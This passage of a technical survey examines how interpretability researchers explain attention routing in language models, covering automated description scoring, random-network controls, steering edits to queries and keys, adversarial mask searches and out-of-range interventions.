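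In Bushnaq and colleagues' clearest example, the interaction depends entirely on distance. The two largest subcomponents in the second layer's queries and keys matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they carry little information about which words are present. Without rotation, the pair would add nearly the same amount everywhere and mostly cancel in the softmax. With rotation, their interaction is strong for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. This produces attention to recent tokens in several heads, which disappears when the interaction is removed from the scores. The always-active query subcomponent also interacts with the key subcomponent for punctuation, but most strongly at longer distances. If position were ignored, the first interaction would be missed and the second would be described incorrectly.

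Normalisation is a smaller problem on any one text, because Kamath and colleagues can treat each token's scale as a constant taken from the run. The expansion then remains exact, although removing a feature would also change the scale. Pair scores computed without text have no run to take the scale from. If a feature has an activation of 4 at a token whose residual stream has norm 40, and 3 at a token where the norm is 20, it contributes 0.10 at the first and 0.15 at the second, so its contribution is larger where its activation is lower.

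Liu and Deng normalise each feature separately. They found that this barely changes the ranking of features compared with no normalisation, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 across the layers of Gemma-2-9B they tested. But neither version includes the length of the whole residual stream, which differs between source tokens and so affects which token gets the most attention.

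## Automated interpretability scores for attention units

A query-key feature pair explains an attention score only if people can tell what the two features mean. Decompositions have too many units to inspect by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe each unit, then test how well the description predicts when the unit is active.

### How a description gets its score

One language model, the explainer, receives passages in which a unit is strongly active and describes what they have in common. A second model receives this description and a set of passages, and predicts where the unit is active. The score measures how closely the predictions match the unit's real activity.

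In simulation scoring, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the second model predicts a number for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. If a unit's activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0, the score is 0.97. Doubling all the predictions would not change the score.

Detection scoring only requires identifying which passages contain a token that activates the unit. A variant called fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage and requires judging whether the marks are in the right places. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mainly use fuzzing, because simulation takes a lot of compute and earlier work had found that fuzzing and simulation scores correlate. Detection and fuzzing are more common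 than simulation in studies from 2025 and 2026.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical detection test. GPT-4o-mini describes a feature from up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly. It then classifies 100 passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share it classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

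Random passages can make this test too easy. Suppose a unit is active on names that follow a title, as in "Aunt Sally", but its description just says "names". All 50 active passages contain a name. If only 5 of the 50 random passages do, the description still scores 95%. If the random passages were replaced with inactive passages that all contain names without titles, it would score 50%.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because they depend on the evaluation setup. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the descriptions. These factors accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did.

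### When a unit is active and what it reads

An attention unit is active at one token because of something at another, so a test of its description can cover when the unit is active, which source tokens it draws from, or both. For example, Kissane and colleagues found an SAE feature that is active on a token if an earlier occurrence of that token was followed by "board". In a text that has already mentioned a blackboard, the feature is active on the second "black" and draws on the earlier "board".

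In a source test, the second model is given the reading token and predicts how much each earlier token contributes. A description can pass this test even if it is useless for predicting when the unit is active. A combined test would also include reading tokens where the unit is inactive, and the model would predict the source only where it predicts activity. If 80% of the activity predictions and 80% of the source predictions are right, and the errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time.

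Source tests are also a weak check on routing, because a source contribution is an attention weight multiplied by a value, and the value alone can determine the result. Suppose a unit's values for "Christmas", "the" and "market" are 10, 0 and 0. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give contributions of 8, 0 and 0, while equal weights give 3.3, 0 and 0. The description "reads from words about Christmas" gets a perfect correlation in both cases, although with equal weights the queries and keys did nothing to pick out the word.

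### Lorsa compared with SAEs

He et al. tested activations and sources separately, comparing Lorsa with SAEs of the same size on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and ran the simulation. For activations, it described each unit from 8 of its strongest contexts. For sources, its input was how much earlier tokens contributed to the unit's strongest activations, measured with z patterns for Lorsa and direct feature attribution for the SAEs. In the simulation, it predicted values from 0 to 10 in four strongly activating contexts and four random ones.

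Each group contained 100 units or features. The 12 layers and two kinds of score gave 24 comparisons. At the 5% level, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. He et al. conclude that the two methods are about equally interpretable.

That reading is reasonable, but the test could easily have missed moderate differences. With 100 units per group, it would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations over 40% of the time. Conversely, about one of 24 comparisons should come out significant by chance even if the methods are identical. The scores also leave out units that are never active, because these have no examples to describe. Most units in both dictionaries were inactive.

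In the source test, GPT-4o could not predict negative values, although a source token can lower a unit's activation. The instructions also recommended mentioning whether a unit often reads from its own token. This is useful, but if many units do so, the explanation "reads from itself" could score well while revealing little about routing. Always predicting the current token would be a helpful baseline.

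Equal source scores also mean different things for the two methods, because only the SAE's contributions use the original attention pattern. If a Lorsa unit reads from the first mention of a surname but the original layer reads from the latest, the description "reads from the first mention of a surname" can still get a perfect score, because the test compares the description only with the unit.

### Human ratings and coherence tests

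Scores for both Lorsa and the SAEs fell in deeper layers. He and colleagues suggest that units there may mix more meanings, or that GPT-4o may be poor at recognising long-range dependencies. Kissane and colleagues' human ratings from 2024 show a similar decline. They examined 30 randomly chosen live features in each layer of GPT-2 Small and judged whether each was interpretable:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
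|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 97% | 87% | 97% | 77% | 97% | 80% | 77% | 70% | 60% | 77% | 80% | 63% |

The average is 89% in the first six layers and 71% in the last six, so the decline is probably not just a weakness of GPT-4o. People may also find long-range patterns harder to recognise. The figures for single layers are rough. With 30 features, a result of 60% is compatible with a true share from about 42% to 75%. The SAEs for Gemma-2B and GELU-2L scored 66% and 83%.

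The raters saw more than GPT-4o did. Besides the strongest examples, they saw passages from randomly chosen activation levels, the source tokens, the heads involved and the feature's effect on predictions. But they did not have to predict anything, so they could accept a plausible explanation of a feature without testing it.

Kissane and colleagues tested the "board" feature more strictly. They wrote a rule that finds the tokens where the feature should be active and compared it with the feature's actual activity. Strong activations nearly always matched the rule, while weak ones included some false positives. In a million tokens, the feature was inactive 68 times when the rule said it should be active. They checked all 68 by hand and found that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because the text gave a stronger reason to repeat some other token. The rule was incomplete because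 it did not exclude these cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection, which doesn't require a written description of each unit. They gave a language model several inputs that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. They counted a subcomponent as active when it was important for the model's output, which brings the test closer to what the model uses. Ignoring importances below 0.1 improved scores drastically and raised the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. With this threshold, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. However, those transcoders replaced MLP layers, so the result does not show how the method compares with other decompositions of attention.

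In the attention layer studied most closely, many subcomponents had clear roles. One value subcomponent responded to "and", "or" and "but", and one output subcomponent responded to the titles and introductions of texts. The query and key sides have separate descriptions, so even if both are good, they don't show whether or why the head matches the two sides.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the top three query, key and value singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. They scored the descriptions by F1, for which random guessing gives 0.143. One head sensibly pairs a query vector for festivals (0.96) with a key vector for months, holidays and seasonal events (1.00). Another pair in the same head combines phrases like "from [place]" (0.85) with "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations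 such as NY (0.67). Both of these descriptions score far above chance, but together they don't explain much. Cho and colleagues explicitly reject the argument that high scores show that the vectors are meaningful, and rely on ablation instead.

### High scores from random networks

The best-known reason for this caution is an experiment by Heap and colleagues. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions used the weights from before training, and others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Some of the latter kept the trained embeddings (the initial vectors for each token). The researchers then used Llama-3.1-70B to describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

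In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a feature for a word such as "trainers". The description "the word 'trainers'" then predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues used the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens to measure how widely the feature was spread. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 1.39. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions.

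Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, only that the average score fails to show it. Later results mostly agree:

- *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of SAE tests, found only slightly higher interpretability scores for the trained version of Pythia-1B than for a random one. The trained version did much better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a known concept such as sentiment. On one other test, the random version scored higher.
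- *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how many input features affect each output feature of a layer. These connections were always sparser in trained networks, while interpretability scores hardly differed between its new SAEs and ordinary ones.
- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high detection scores for features of a random GPT-2, but the features did not recur when training started from a different random seed. It suggests recurrence as an additional check.
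- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clear gap using a different way of discovering features. Random versions of three models scored 0.60 to 0.68, and the trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The average detection score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. However, this restriction still allows a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In another version, random weights fixed what activated each feature, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The detection score therefore barely distinguished an SAE with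 restricted output directions from an ordinary one, but it did distinguish features whose activity was random.

These experiments concern features in general, not routing. A similar control for attention would randomise only a layer's query and key weights, train a decomposition on the altered layer and score the resulting units. The "Christmas" example suggests that source scores could stay high, because the values would still pick out particular words. If the scores did stay high, high scores on the original layer would be evidence about what its units copy, but not about why the layer attends where it does.

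### Real units with poor descriptions

A low score is also weak evidence against a unit. Many of Cho and colleagues' singular vectors scored zero, even though they are directions in the model's weights. Cho and colleagues suspect that some have abstract functions that a description of the text doesn't capture. Bushnaq and colleagues' automatic labels missed two query subcomponents that are active on the tokens right after the first token of a text, a pattern that an explainer is unlikely to detect if it is given only short excerpts.

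Luger and colleagues had a similar problem with the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. They could not describe its behaviour precisely enough to test. They note that, given a clear description, a language model could check every example in the dataset and point out the exceptions.

Researchers who choose between decompositions by interpretability score will tend to favor units tied to particular words over units that respond to position or abstract relations. In an attention layer, the position and relation units may be the ones that determine routing.

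### What the strongest examples leave out

Most descriptions start from a unit's strongest activations, which are a tiny and unusual sample. He et al. collected each Lorsa unit's 16 strongest activations from 100 million tokens of text. An average unit is active on about 1% of tokens, so these are 16 of roughly a million activations. If a unit has an activation of 10 on 1% of the tokens where it is active and 1 on the rest, the explainer is given only activations of 10, but the activations of 1 make up 91% of the unit's total activation.

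Random test passages don't fully solve this. If a unit is active on one token in 100,000, four random contexts of 256 tokens will almost always contain no activation. They can show that a description predicts activation where there is none, but not that it misses the unit's weaker activity.

He et al. tested a Lorsa unit on every pair of numbers below 100 and established that it covers numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6. Their description of the same unit from its strongest examples in ordinary text was "ending with 4 or 6", which leaves out 5.

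Luger and colleagues found larger gaps with HeadVis, their tool for viewing an attention head's behaviour across a whole dataset. None of the answer-selection head's strongest examples was a multiple-choice question, so a description based on them would have missed the behaviour the head was known for. The line-width head's attention from the end of a year to its leading 1 seemed to cover the years 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

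A third head was even harder to interpret. Its strongest examples involved places, people and teams, with no obvious rule. The researchers noticed that it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. They then wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

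Yet the rule did not clearly fit the head's ordinary examples. In one, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on an unrelated "a". The text was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written features for Zambia at that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, so the mismatch between countries seems to explain only part of the attention. A model that reads only the text could not have predicted that the head would attend to this "a".

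### Building a score for query-key pairs

A better score would test the two sides together, against the original head's attention scores. Take the proposed explanation "verbs like 'is' attend to 'it'". One can collect new passages with all four combinations of matching and non-matching tokens, keeping the distance between them the same. Here are made-up average scores for two heads:

| Reading token | Source token | Head A | Head B |
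|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "it" | 6 | 5 |
| "is" | "the" | 2 | 1 |
| "runs" | "it" | 1 | 5 |
| "runs" | "the" | 1 | 1 |

Both heads favour "it" over "the" by 4 when the reading token is "is", so examples with "is" would support the explanation equally well for both. But head B favours "it" just as much when the reading token is "runs". To isolate the interaction, one subtracts the second preference from the first:

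$$I = \big(s_{\text{is, it}} - s_{\text{is, the}}\big) - \big(s_{\text{runs, it}} - s_{\text{runs, the}}\big)$$

This gives 4 for head A and 0 for head B. Only head A matches the verb with "it". The calculation also removes any term that depends only on the reading token, since that term would cancel in the softmax.

A language model could automate this score by reading only the explanation and predicting which pairs in each set of four get the higher attention scores. The passages should cover the full range of scores, including weak and negative ones. They should also include contrasts that separate the explanation from its most likely rivals, such as uncapitalised names when the rival explanation is capital letters. Lee and colleagues build such contrasts into their covariance method, but a person has to think of each one. A language model could instead propose several explanations that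 fit the same examples and write sentences for which those explanations give different predictions.

Two controls would show whether the score measures routing. One swaps explanations between pairs, and the other randomises the head's query and key weights. If accuracy barely falls in either case, the predictions probably rely on something other than the match between the two tokens.

The explanation may also need to refer to features instead of words, as the Zambia example suggests. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for a head that helps a model find the opposite of "large". It describes the features that contribute to the query, such as one for large quantities, and the source-token features that contribute to the key.

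*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) points out that one cannot insert a description in ordinary language into a model's computation. This is true even of a description that predicts every attention score. The paper instead explains heads with short programs, and tests the programs by running the model with them in place of the heads.

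## Interventions that test routing

Replacing a head with a program shows whether the program works on the texts used, but a wrong explanation may work on those texts as well as the right one. An intervention, which changes something inside the model, can distinguish the two. If a head attends to "Sally" because "Sally" is a name, removing the "name" feature from that token should shift the head's attention to other tokens. Any decomposition that gives the right reason should show the same shift when the feature is removed.

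*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, gives some evidence that matching attention patterns aren't enough to show fidelity. Average attention correlated strongly between the models it compared, with $r^2$ between 0.75 and 0.98, but the effects of ablations agreed much less. A decomposition could differ from its model in the same way, although two different models are a harder case.

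### Making the same edit twice

A replacement layer reads the same residual stream as the original layer, so researchers can easily apply the same edit to both. They subtract a feature's direction, scaled by its activation, from one token's vector and let both layers recompute their attention patterns. Other decompositions need a rule that translates an edit in the explanation into an edit in the model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats this rule as part of the explanation being tested. If removing one Lorsa unit is supposed to correspond to removing half the output of each of two heads, a mismatch may come from the unit or from that correspondence.

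Testing routing requires interventions on the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, points out that the effects of perturbing a replacement model agree by definition with the graph extracted from it. The paper therefore ablates features in the unmodified original and compares the effects with the graph's predictions.

This test can't evaluate a decomposition that copies its attention pattern from the original layer. If it copies the pattern after the edit, the two patterns match automatically, and if it keeps the pattern from before the edit, the edit can't affect it.

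An edit to the residual stream changes a token's query, key and value together, so a change in the output may have nothing to do with routing. Editing what only one of the three reads is more informative:

| Edit | What can change in the head | Routing error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a source token | The output, but not the pattern | Reading from the wrong token |
| Key of a source token | Attention to that token, relative to the others | Responding to the wrong feature of the source token |
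| Query of the reading token | Attention to every source token | Responding to the wrong feature of the reading token, or to none |

The three-token example showed that a value edit can expose misplaced attention. Within a single layer, however, it gives no more information than comparing source contributions, because setting a token's value to zero removes exactly that token's contribution. It also can't distinguish a head that attends to names from one that attends to capital letters, because editing values leaves both heads' attention patterns unchanged.

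A key edit can, but the wrong decomposition may respond a little too. Let the "name" feature lie along (1, 0) and "capital" along (0.6, 0.8), and let "Sally" have both with an activation of 1, so that its vector is (1.6, 0.8). The original head reads along (0.8, −0.6), which ignores capitals, and the decomposition reads along (0.6, 0.8). Both are scaled to give "Sally" a score of 4, and two other tokens have scores of 0. Removing "name" from the key leaves (0.6, 0.8):

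| | Score before | Score after | Attention to "Sally" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Decomposition | 4 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The decomposition loses some attention only because the two directions overlap. Checking only that attention falls in both the original layer and the decomposition would miss this error, so the test also has to compare how much it falls in each.

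### Response agreement

Write $\Delta a_e$ for the change that edit $e$ makes in the original's attention pattern and $\Delta \hat a_e$ for the change it makes in the decomposition's. A simple measure of response agreement is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert \Delta a_e - \Delta \hat a_e \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert \Delta a_e \rVert^2}$$

$R$ equals 1 if the two always respond identically and 0 if the decomposition never responds. It is negative if the decomposition moves its attention the wrong way. In the example above, $R$ is 0.31. The same formula works for the layer's output or the model's logits (its scores for possible next tokens).

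Asiaee uses a more general form, which compares the two results after the edit instead of the two changes:

$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\, d(\text{original after the edit},\ \text{explanation after the edit})\,\big]$$

where $d$ is any measure of disagreement between 0 and 1, such as the total variation between two patterns. $F$ also penalises patterns that differed before the edit, which $R$ ignores. But it can look very good when most edits do nothing. If 95 of 100 edits leave the original's pattern alone and the other five each move 63% of its attention, a decomposition that starts with the right patterns and never responds has an $F$ of 0.97 and an $R$ of 0.

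Both numbers depend on which edits are averaged. Asiaee gives the example of swapping each internal variable between two runs with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.1 tests mild disturbances and 0.5 tests much more severe ones, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without a description of the edits.

The softmax can also hide a wrong response. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, two separate feature interactions drew attention to "Sue". If each added 4 to its score and two other tokens had scores of 0, removing one interaction would lower the attention only from 0.999 to 0.965. In a decomposition that gave all 8 to the other interaction, the attention would stay at 0.999, and few pattern measures would detect the difference. Comparing changes in the score for "Sue" relative to the other tokens would reveal the error, because the score would fall by 4 in the model and not at all in the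 decomposition. Removing each interaction separately would also reveal it.

### Steering attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues explained attention scores by expanding them into feature pairs, then tested these explanations by editing keys and queries. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they chose the heads that carried most of the influence from "Sally" to the answer. They scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the input to these heads' query-key circuits, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it.

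Removing the features stopped the copying completely, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. The same heads also tend to attend to names in general, but that alone evidently wasn't enough to sustain the copying.

Kamath and colleagues used the prompt about the yellow banana to test edits to the queries of what they call concordance heads, which attend to "banana" when the colour matches, and discordance heads, which attend to it when the colour doesn't match. They strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of both groups. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate steering strengths.

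This is the more convincing of the two experiments. A crude disturbance might stop a head from attending, but it is less likely to make another group of heads attend to the same token at the same time, in the direction predicted from the feature pairs.

Kamath and colleagues also scaled the heads' outputs directly. Scaling up a single concordance or discordance head was enough to flip the answer, and scaling up several had a stronger effect. This intervention tests the effect of the heads' outputs but doesn't explain why the heads attend where they do. Concordance heads needed stronger steering to change "No" to "Yes" than discordance heads needed to change "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one discordance head may be enough to reject it.

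Two further prompts gave similar results:

- In French, the model completes "the opposite of 'small' is" with the word for "big". When the researchers weakened "opposite" features in the queries, it began to predict "small" itself and its synonyms. Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.
- In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, they weakened "correct answer" features in the keys of option B and, in some runs, added them to the keys of A or C. They report that these edits confirmed the mechanism.

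Part of each result was certain in advance because the expansion uses the model's own weights. If the normalisation is held fixed, removing a feature from the keys must lower the score by exactly the terms that contain it. The experiments could still have failed if other feature pairs had kept the attention in place, or if the model had produced its answer without these heads. A further control would remove an equally large feature that the expansion gives no role, to test whether the effect is specific.

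The method computes no attention patterns of its own, so none of these experiments compares a second set of patterns with the original layer's. If a Lorsa layer replaced the original, the same yellow-to-red edit would test whether the units that attend to "banana" switch as the heads do.

### Later heads that compensate

To get these effects on "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect a "hydra head" effect, in which one head stops attending to a token and a head in a later layer starts attending to it, making up for the loss.

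As a control, Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, and they then needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. Freezing blocks every later change in attention, helpful or not, so the control shows only that these changes protected the answer on balance. It doesn't identify the heads responsible, and they leave a closer study to future work.

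Because later heads can compensate for an intervention, a small change in the output is weak evidence against an explanation. Suppose the steered heads add 3 to the logit for "Sally", and later heads add 2 when the steered heads stop. The logit then falls by 1 in an ordinary run and by 3 in a run with frozen patterns. Someone who saw only the ordinary run might conclude that the feature pair hardly matters.

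Compensation by later heads doesn't affect the attention pattern in the edited layer, because those heads come after it. If a decomposition replaces the whole model, the comparison is worth running both with later patterns frozen and with them free. A replacement that matches the original only when they are frozen has probably captured the edited heads but missed the compensation. Frozen runs alone would hide that error, since compensation is itself routing.

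### Removing every combination of unneeded parts

So far each edit has removed a part that supposedly matters. Bushnaq and colleagues test the opposite claim, that the remaining parts don't matter. The test multiplies each subcomponent $c$ of their weight decomposition by a mask that depends on its importance $g_c$ at the current token:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength whatever $r_c$ is, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every choice of $r_c$.

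Removing all the unneeded parts together is only one of these choices, and it doesn't detect parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of "Sally" and another subtracts 3, leaving a score of 4 against two tokens at 0. Removing both parts leaves the score at 4, and "Sally" still gets 0.96 of the attention. Removing only the first lowers the score to 1 and the attention to 0.58. So when this attention matters for the prediction, the decomposition has to either count both parts as important or exclude them.

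Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a component that produces the original's output on that text and call it important only there. One more component, never important, would make the sum equal the original weights. This lookup table passes the test that removes all unimportant components at once, although it contains nothing about how the model works. It should fail when some of the unimportant components remain, because they interfere with one another. The stricter requirement also allows explanations to be combined. If two sets of components each explain a different text, both sets together should still work on both texts.

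There are far too many combinations to try, so the researchers search for damaging ones. An optimiser adjusts the $r_c$ step by step to increase the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition on random masks alone, such a search found combinations that were worse than random guessing, which is why they added the adversary to training. Their final decomposition gave these results:

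| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence of the predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Uniform guessing would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the masked model is confidently wrong at 320 steps. All of the damage comes from parts that were supposed to be unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this and think much more is achievable, but they argue against demanding complete robustness because a network may contain more circuits than it has neurons. In that case, the idle circuits each add a little noise to every computation. For example, if 50 idle parts each add 0.1 to some quantity and another 50 each subtract 0.1, they cancel. With random strengths, their sum is typically about 0.3, but an adversary can keep the 50 positive parts and drop the 50 negative ones to get 5. An adversarial test would therefore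 reject a decomposition that most people would accept as correct.

To make this harder, they force the adversary to use the same $r_c$ on all 128 texts in a batch, so it can't tailor the noise to each one. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals someone might really perform, such as deleting the parts involved in biology, on the inputs that person cares about. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

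This seems right, but a large divergence is still hard to interpret. The 40.2 could come from many harmless bits of noise or from a serious mistake about a few parts. The search covers all 24 weight matrices, so it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from queries and keys. Repeating the attack on one matrix at a time would help. The search also measures only predictions, so an adversary that used only query and key parts to find the largest change in the attention patterns would test routing more directly.

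Bushnaq and colleagues measured attention after removing the query subcomponent responsible for attention to recent tokens. Removing other query subcomponents had very little effect on average attention. This is a useful but limited control, because the subcomponent they singled out is also the largest and is almost always active.

### Sufficiency, necessity and one attention head

Yan and colleagues test selected groups of units in two directions. They score a model $M$ on a task by its average margin $Q(M)$, the logit for the right answers minus the logit for wrong ones. For a selected set of units $S$, they either keep $S$ and set every other unit to its mean activation, or do the reverse:

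$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{Q(\text{only } S \text{ kept})}{Q(\text{all units})}, \qquad \text{necessity drop} = Q(\text{all units}) - Q(S \text{ removed})$$

If the margin is 4 with all units, 3.6 with only $S$ and 0.5 without $S$, sufficiency is $3.6/4 = 0.9$ and the necessity drop is $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$. The units are chosen on one set of examples and tested on another.

Neither a sufficiency test nor a necessity test is enough by itself. When either of two units can produce a behavior, keeping only one preserves it fully, but removing one causes no drop. When the behavior requires both units, removing one causes a large drop, but keeping only one preserves little of it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares these cases to OR and AND gates and combines both interventions to tell them apart. Heads that compensate for each other are like an OR gate, so a necessity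 test tends to underrate them.

Sufficiency can also exceed 1, because a set may leave out units that worked against the right answer. Some of Yan and colleagues' circuits have a sufficiency of at least 1. These circuits perform well on the task but describe the model incompletely.

Most of these tests concern MLP matrices and task answers. For attention, Yan and colleagues report one case in GPT-2 Small where they measured the attention pattern itself. They first used the weights alone to compute how strongly query and key units interact in each head. They then tested the five strongest pairs in each of the 144 heads on three prompts, for a total of 2,160 evaluations. The clearest response came from head 3 of layer 9 on "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked".

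| Comparison | Mean KL between attention patterns |
|---|---|
| Original head and its reconstruction | 0.04 |
| Reconstruction with and without query unit 266 | 2.50 |

After the removal, attention shifted sharply to the first token, and one attention weight changed by 0.775. This fits the unit's measured contributions, since the unit and its partner key unit together lowered the score of "When" and raised the scores of most later tokens.

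The first KL figure supports the reconstruction as a description of where this head attends on this prompt. The second shows that the reconstruction depends heavily on unit 266, but it doesn't show whether the original head does, because Yan and colleagues edited only the reconstruction. To complete the test, they could subtract the same vector from the original head's query and compare the two new patterns. The patterns were close before the edit, so it would probably change both in similar ways, but the comparison is needed to confirm this.

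A stronger test would remove from the text whatever unit 266 detects. If the unit is a real part of the head, the original head's attention should then move towards the first token too.

The case is also the most striking of 2,160 evaluations. An effect that occurs by chance once in 1,000 evaluations would be expected about twice in a search of this size. Yan and colleagues describe the result as a single selected case, and it tests only necessity. It shows that units of this kind can control a head's attention, but not how often they do. Reporting the distribution of pattern changes over all 2,160 evaluations, or testing the chosen pair on new prompts, would be more informative.

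### Edits that push activations out of their normal range

A common objection to all such experiments is that editing a model may put it in a state that no real text produces, so it may behave abnormally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each coordinate is normal. They also found that three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, produce abnormal states in practice.

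Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For instance, an edit along a direction that $W_{QK}$ maps to zero doesn't change any attention score. A pernicious departure activates a hidden pathway that the model never uses on real text, and may produce the result the researcher expected. The steering experiments on Claude may have this problem, because Kamath and colleagues pushed some features to negative values and added others that weren't there.

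Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test with known answers by planting dormant pathways in four language models. A planted unit activates only when its input goes beyond anything seen on the test prompts, so the models behave as before until someone intervenes. Switching the pathways off then shows which interventions succeeded only because of them.

An edited activation's distance from normal activations was a poor indicator of whether the intervention worked through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that used the planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the genuine successes, so a small edit is weak evidence that an intervention is genuine.

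Liu and Chen got better results by examining neurons downstream of the edit. They held each one within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This separated the two kinds of success well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, but often failed when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. For one method on one task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but the researchers had deliberately barred that method from the directions carrying the genuine signal. Hidden pathways may therefore be uncommon in ordinary experiments, though the check can miss the hardest cases. The pathways the researchers planted ran through MLP neurons. A version of the check for attention could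 hold later attention scores within their normal range.

Extreme edits also make it harder to compare a model with its decomposition. Training fits a replacement layer only to normal activations, so its outputs may differ from the original layer's far outside that range, even if it describes the layer's ordinary routing correctly.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) avoids choosing a steering strength altogether. It either removes exactly the component present along a direction $v$, or replaces it with the value from a real run on a different prompt:

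$$h \leftarrow h + \big(\langle h', v\rangle - \langle h, v\rangle\big)\, v$$

where $h$ is the current activation, $h'$ is the one from the other run and $v$ has length 1. For the banana prompt, this would mean copying the relevant part of the query from a run in which the text says "red". The value is then one the model really produces, although the circle example shows that its combination with everything else may still be unusual.

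### What replaces the removed activation

Removing a feature means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the conclusion. Suppose a query feature has an activation of 3 at the reading token, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the score of "Sally". The total score of "Sally" is 4, and two other tokens have scores of 0.

| Replacement for the activation of 3 | New score | Attention to "Sally" |
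|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 4 | 0.96 |
| Its average over a dataset, 2 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Its value on a contrasting prompt, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Zero | 1 | 0.58 |

The feature looks unimportant when it is replaced with its average value, but important when it is set to zero. Both results are correct, because setting the feature to zero shows what the head does without it, while using the average shows whether the head needs more of it than usual. Using the value from a contrasting prompt shows whether the feature explains the difference between two particular texts, which is often what researchers want to know about routing.

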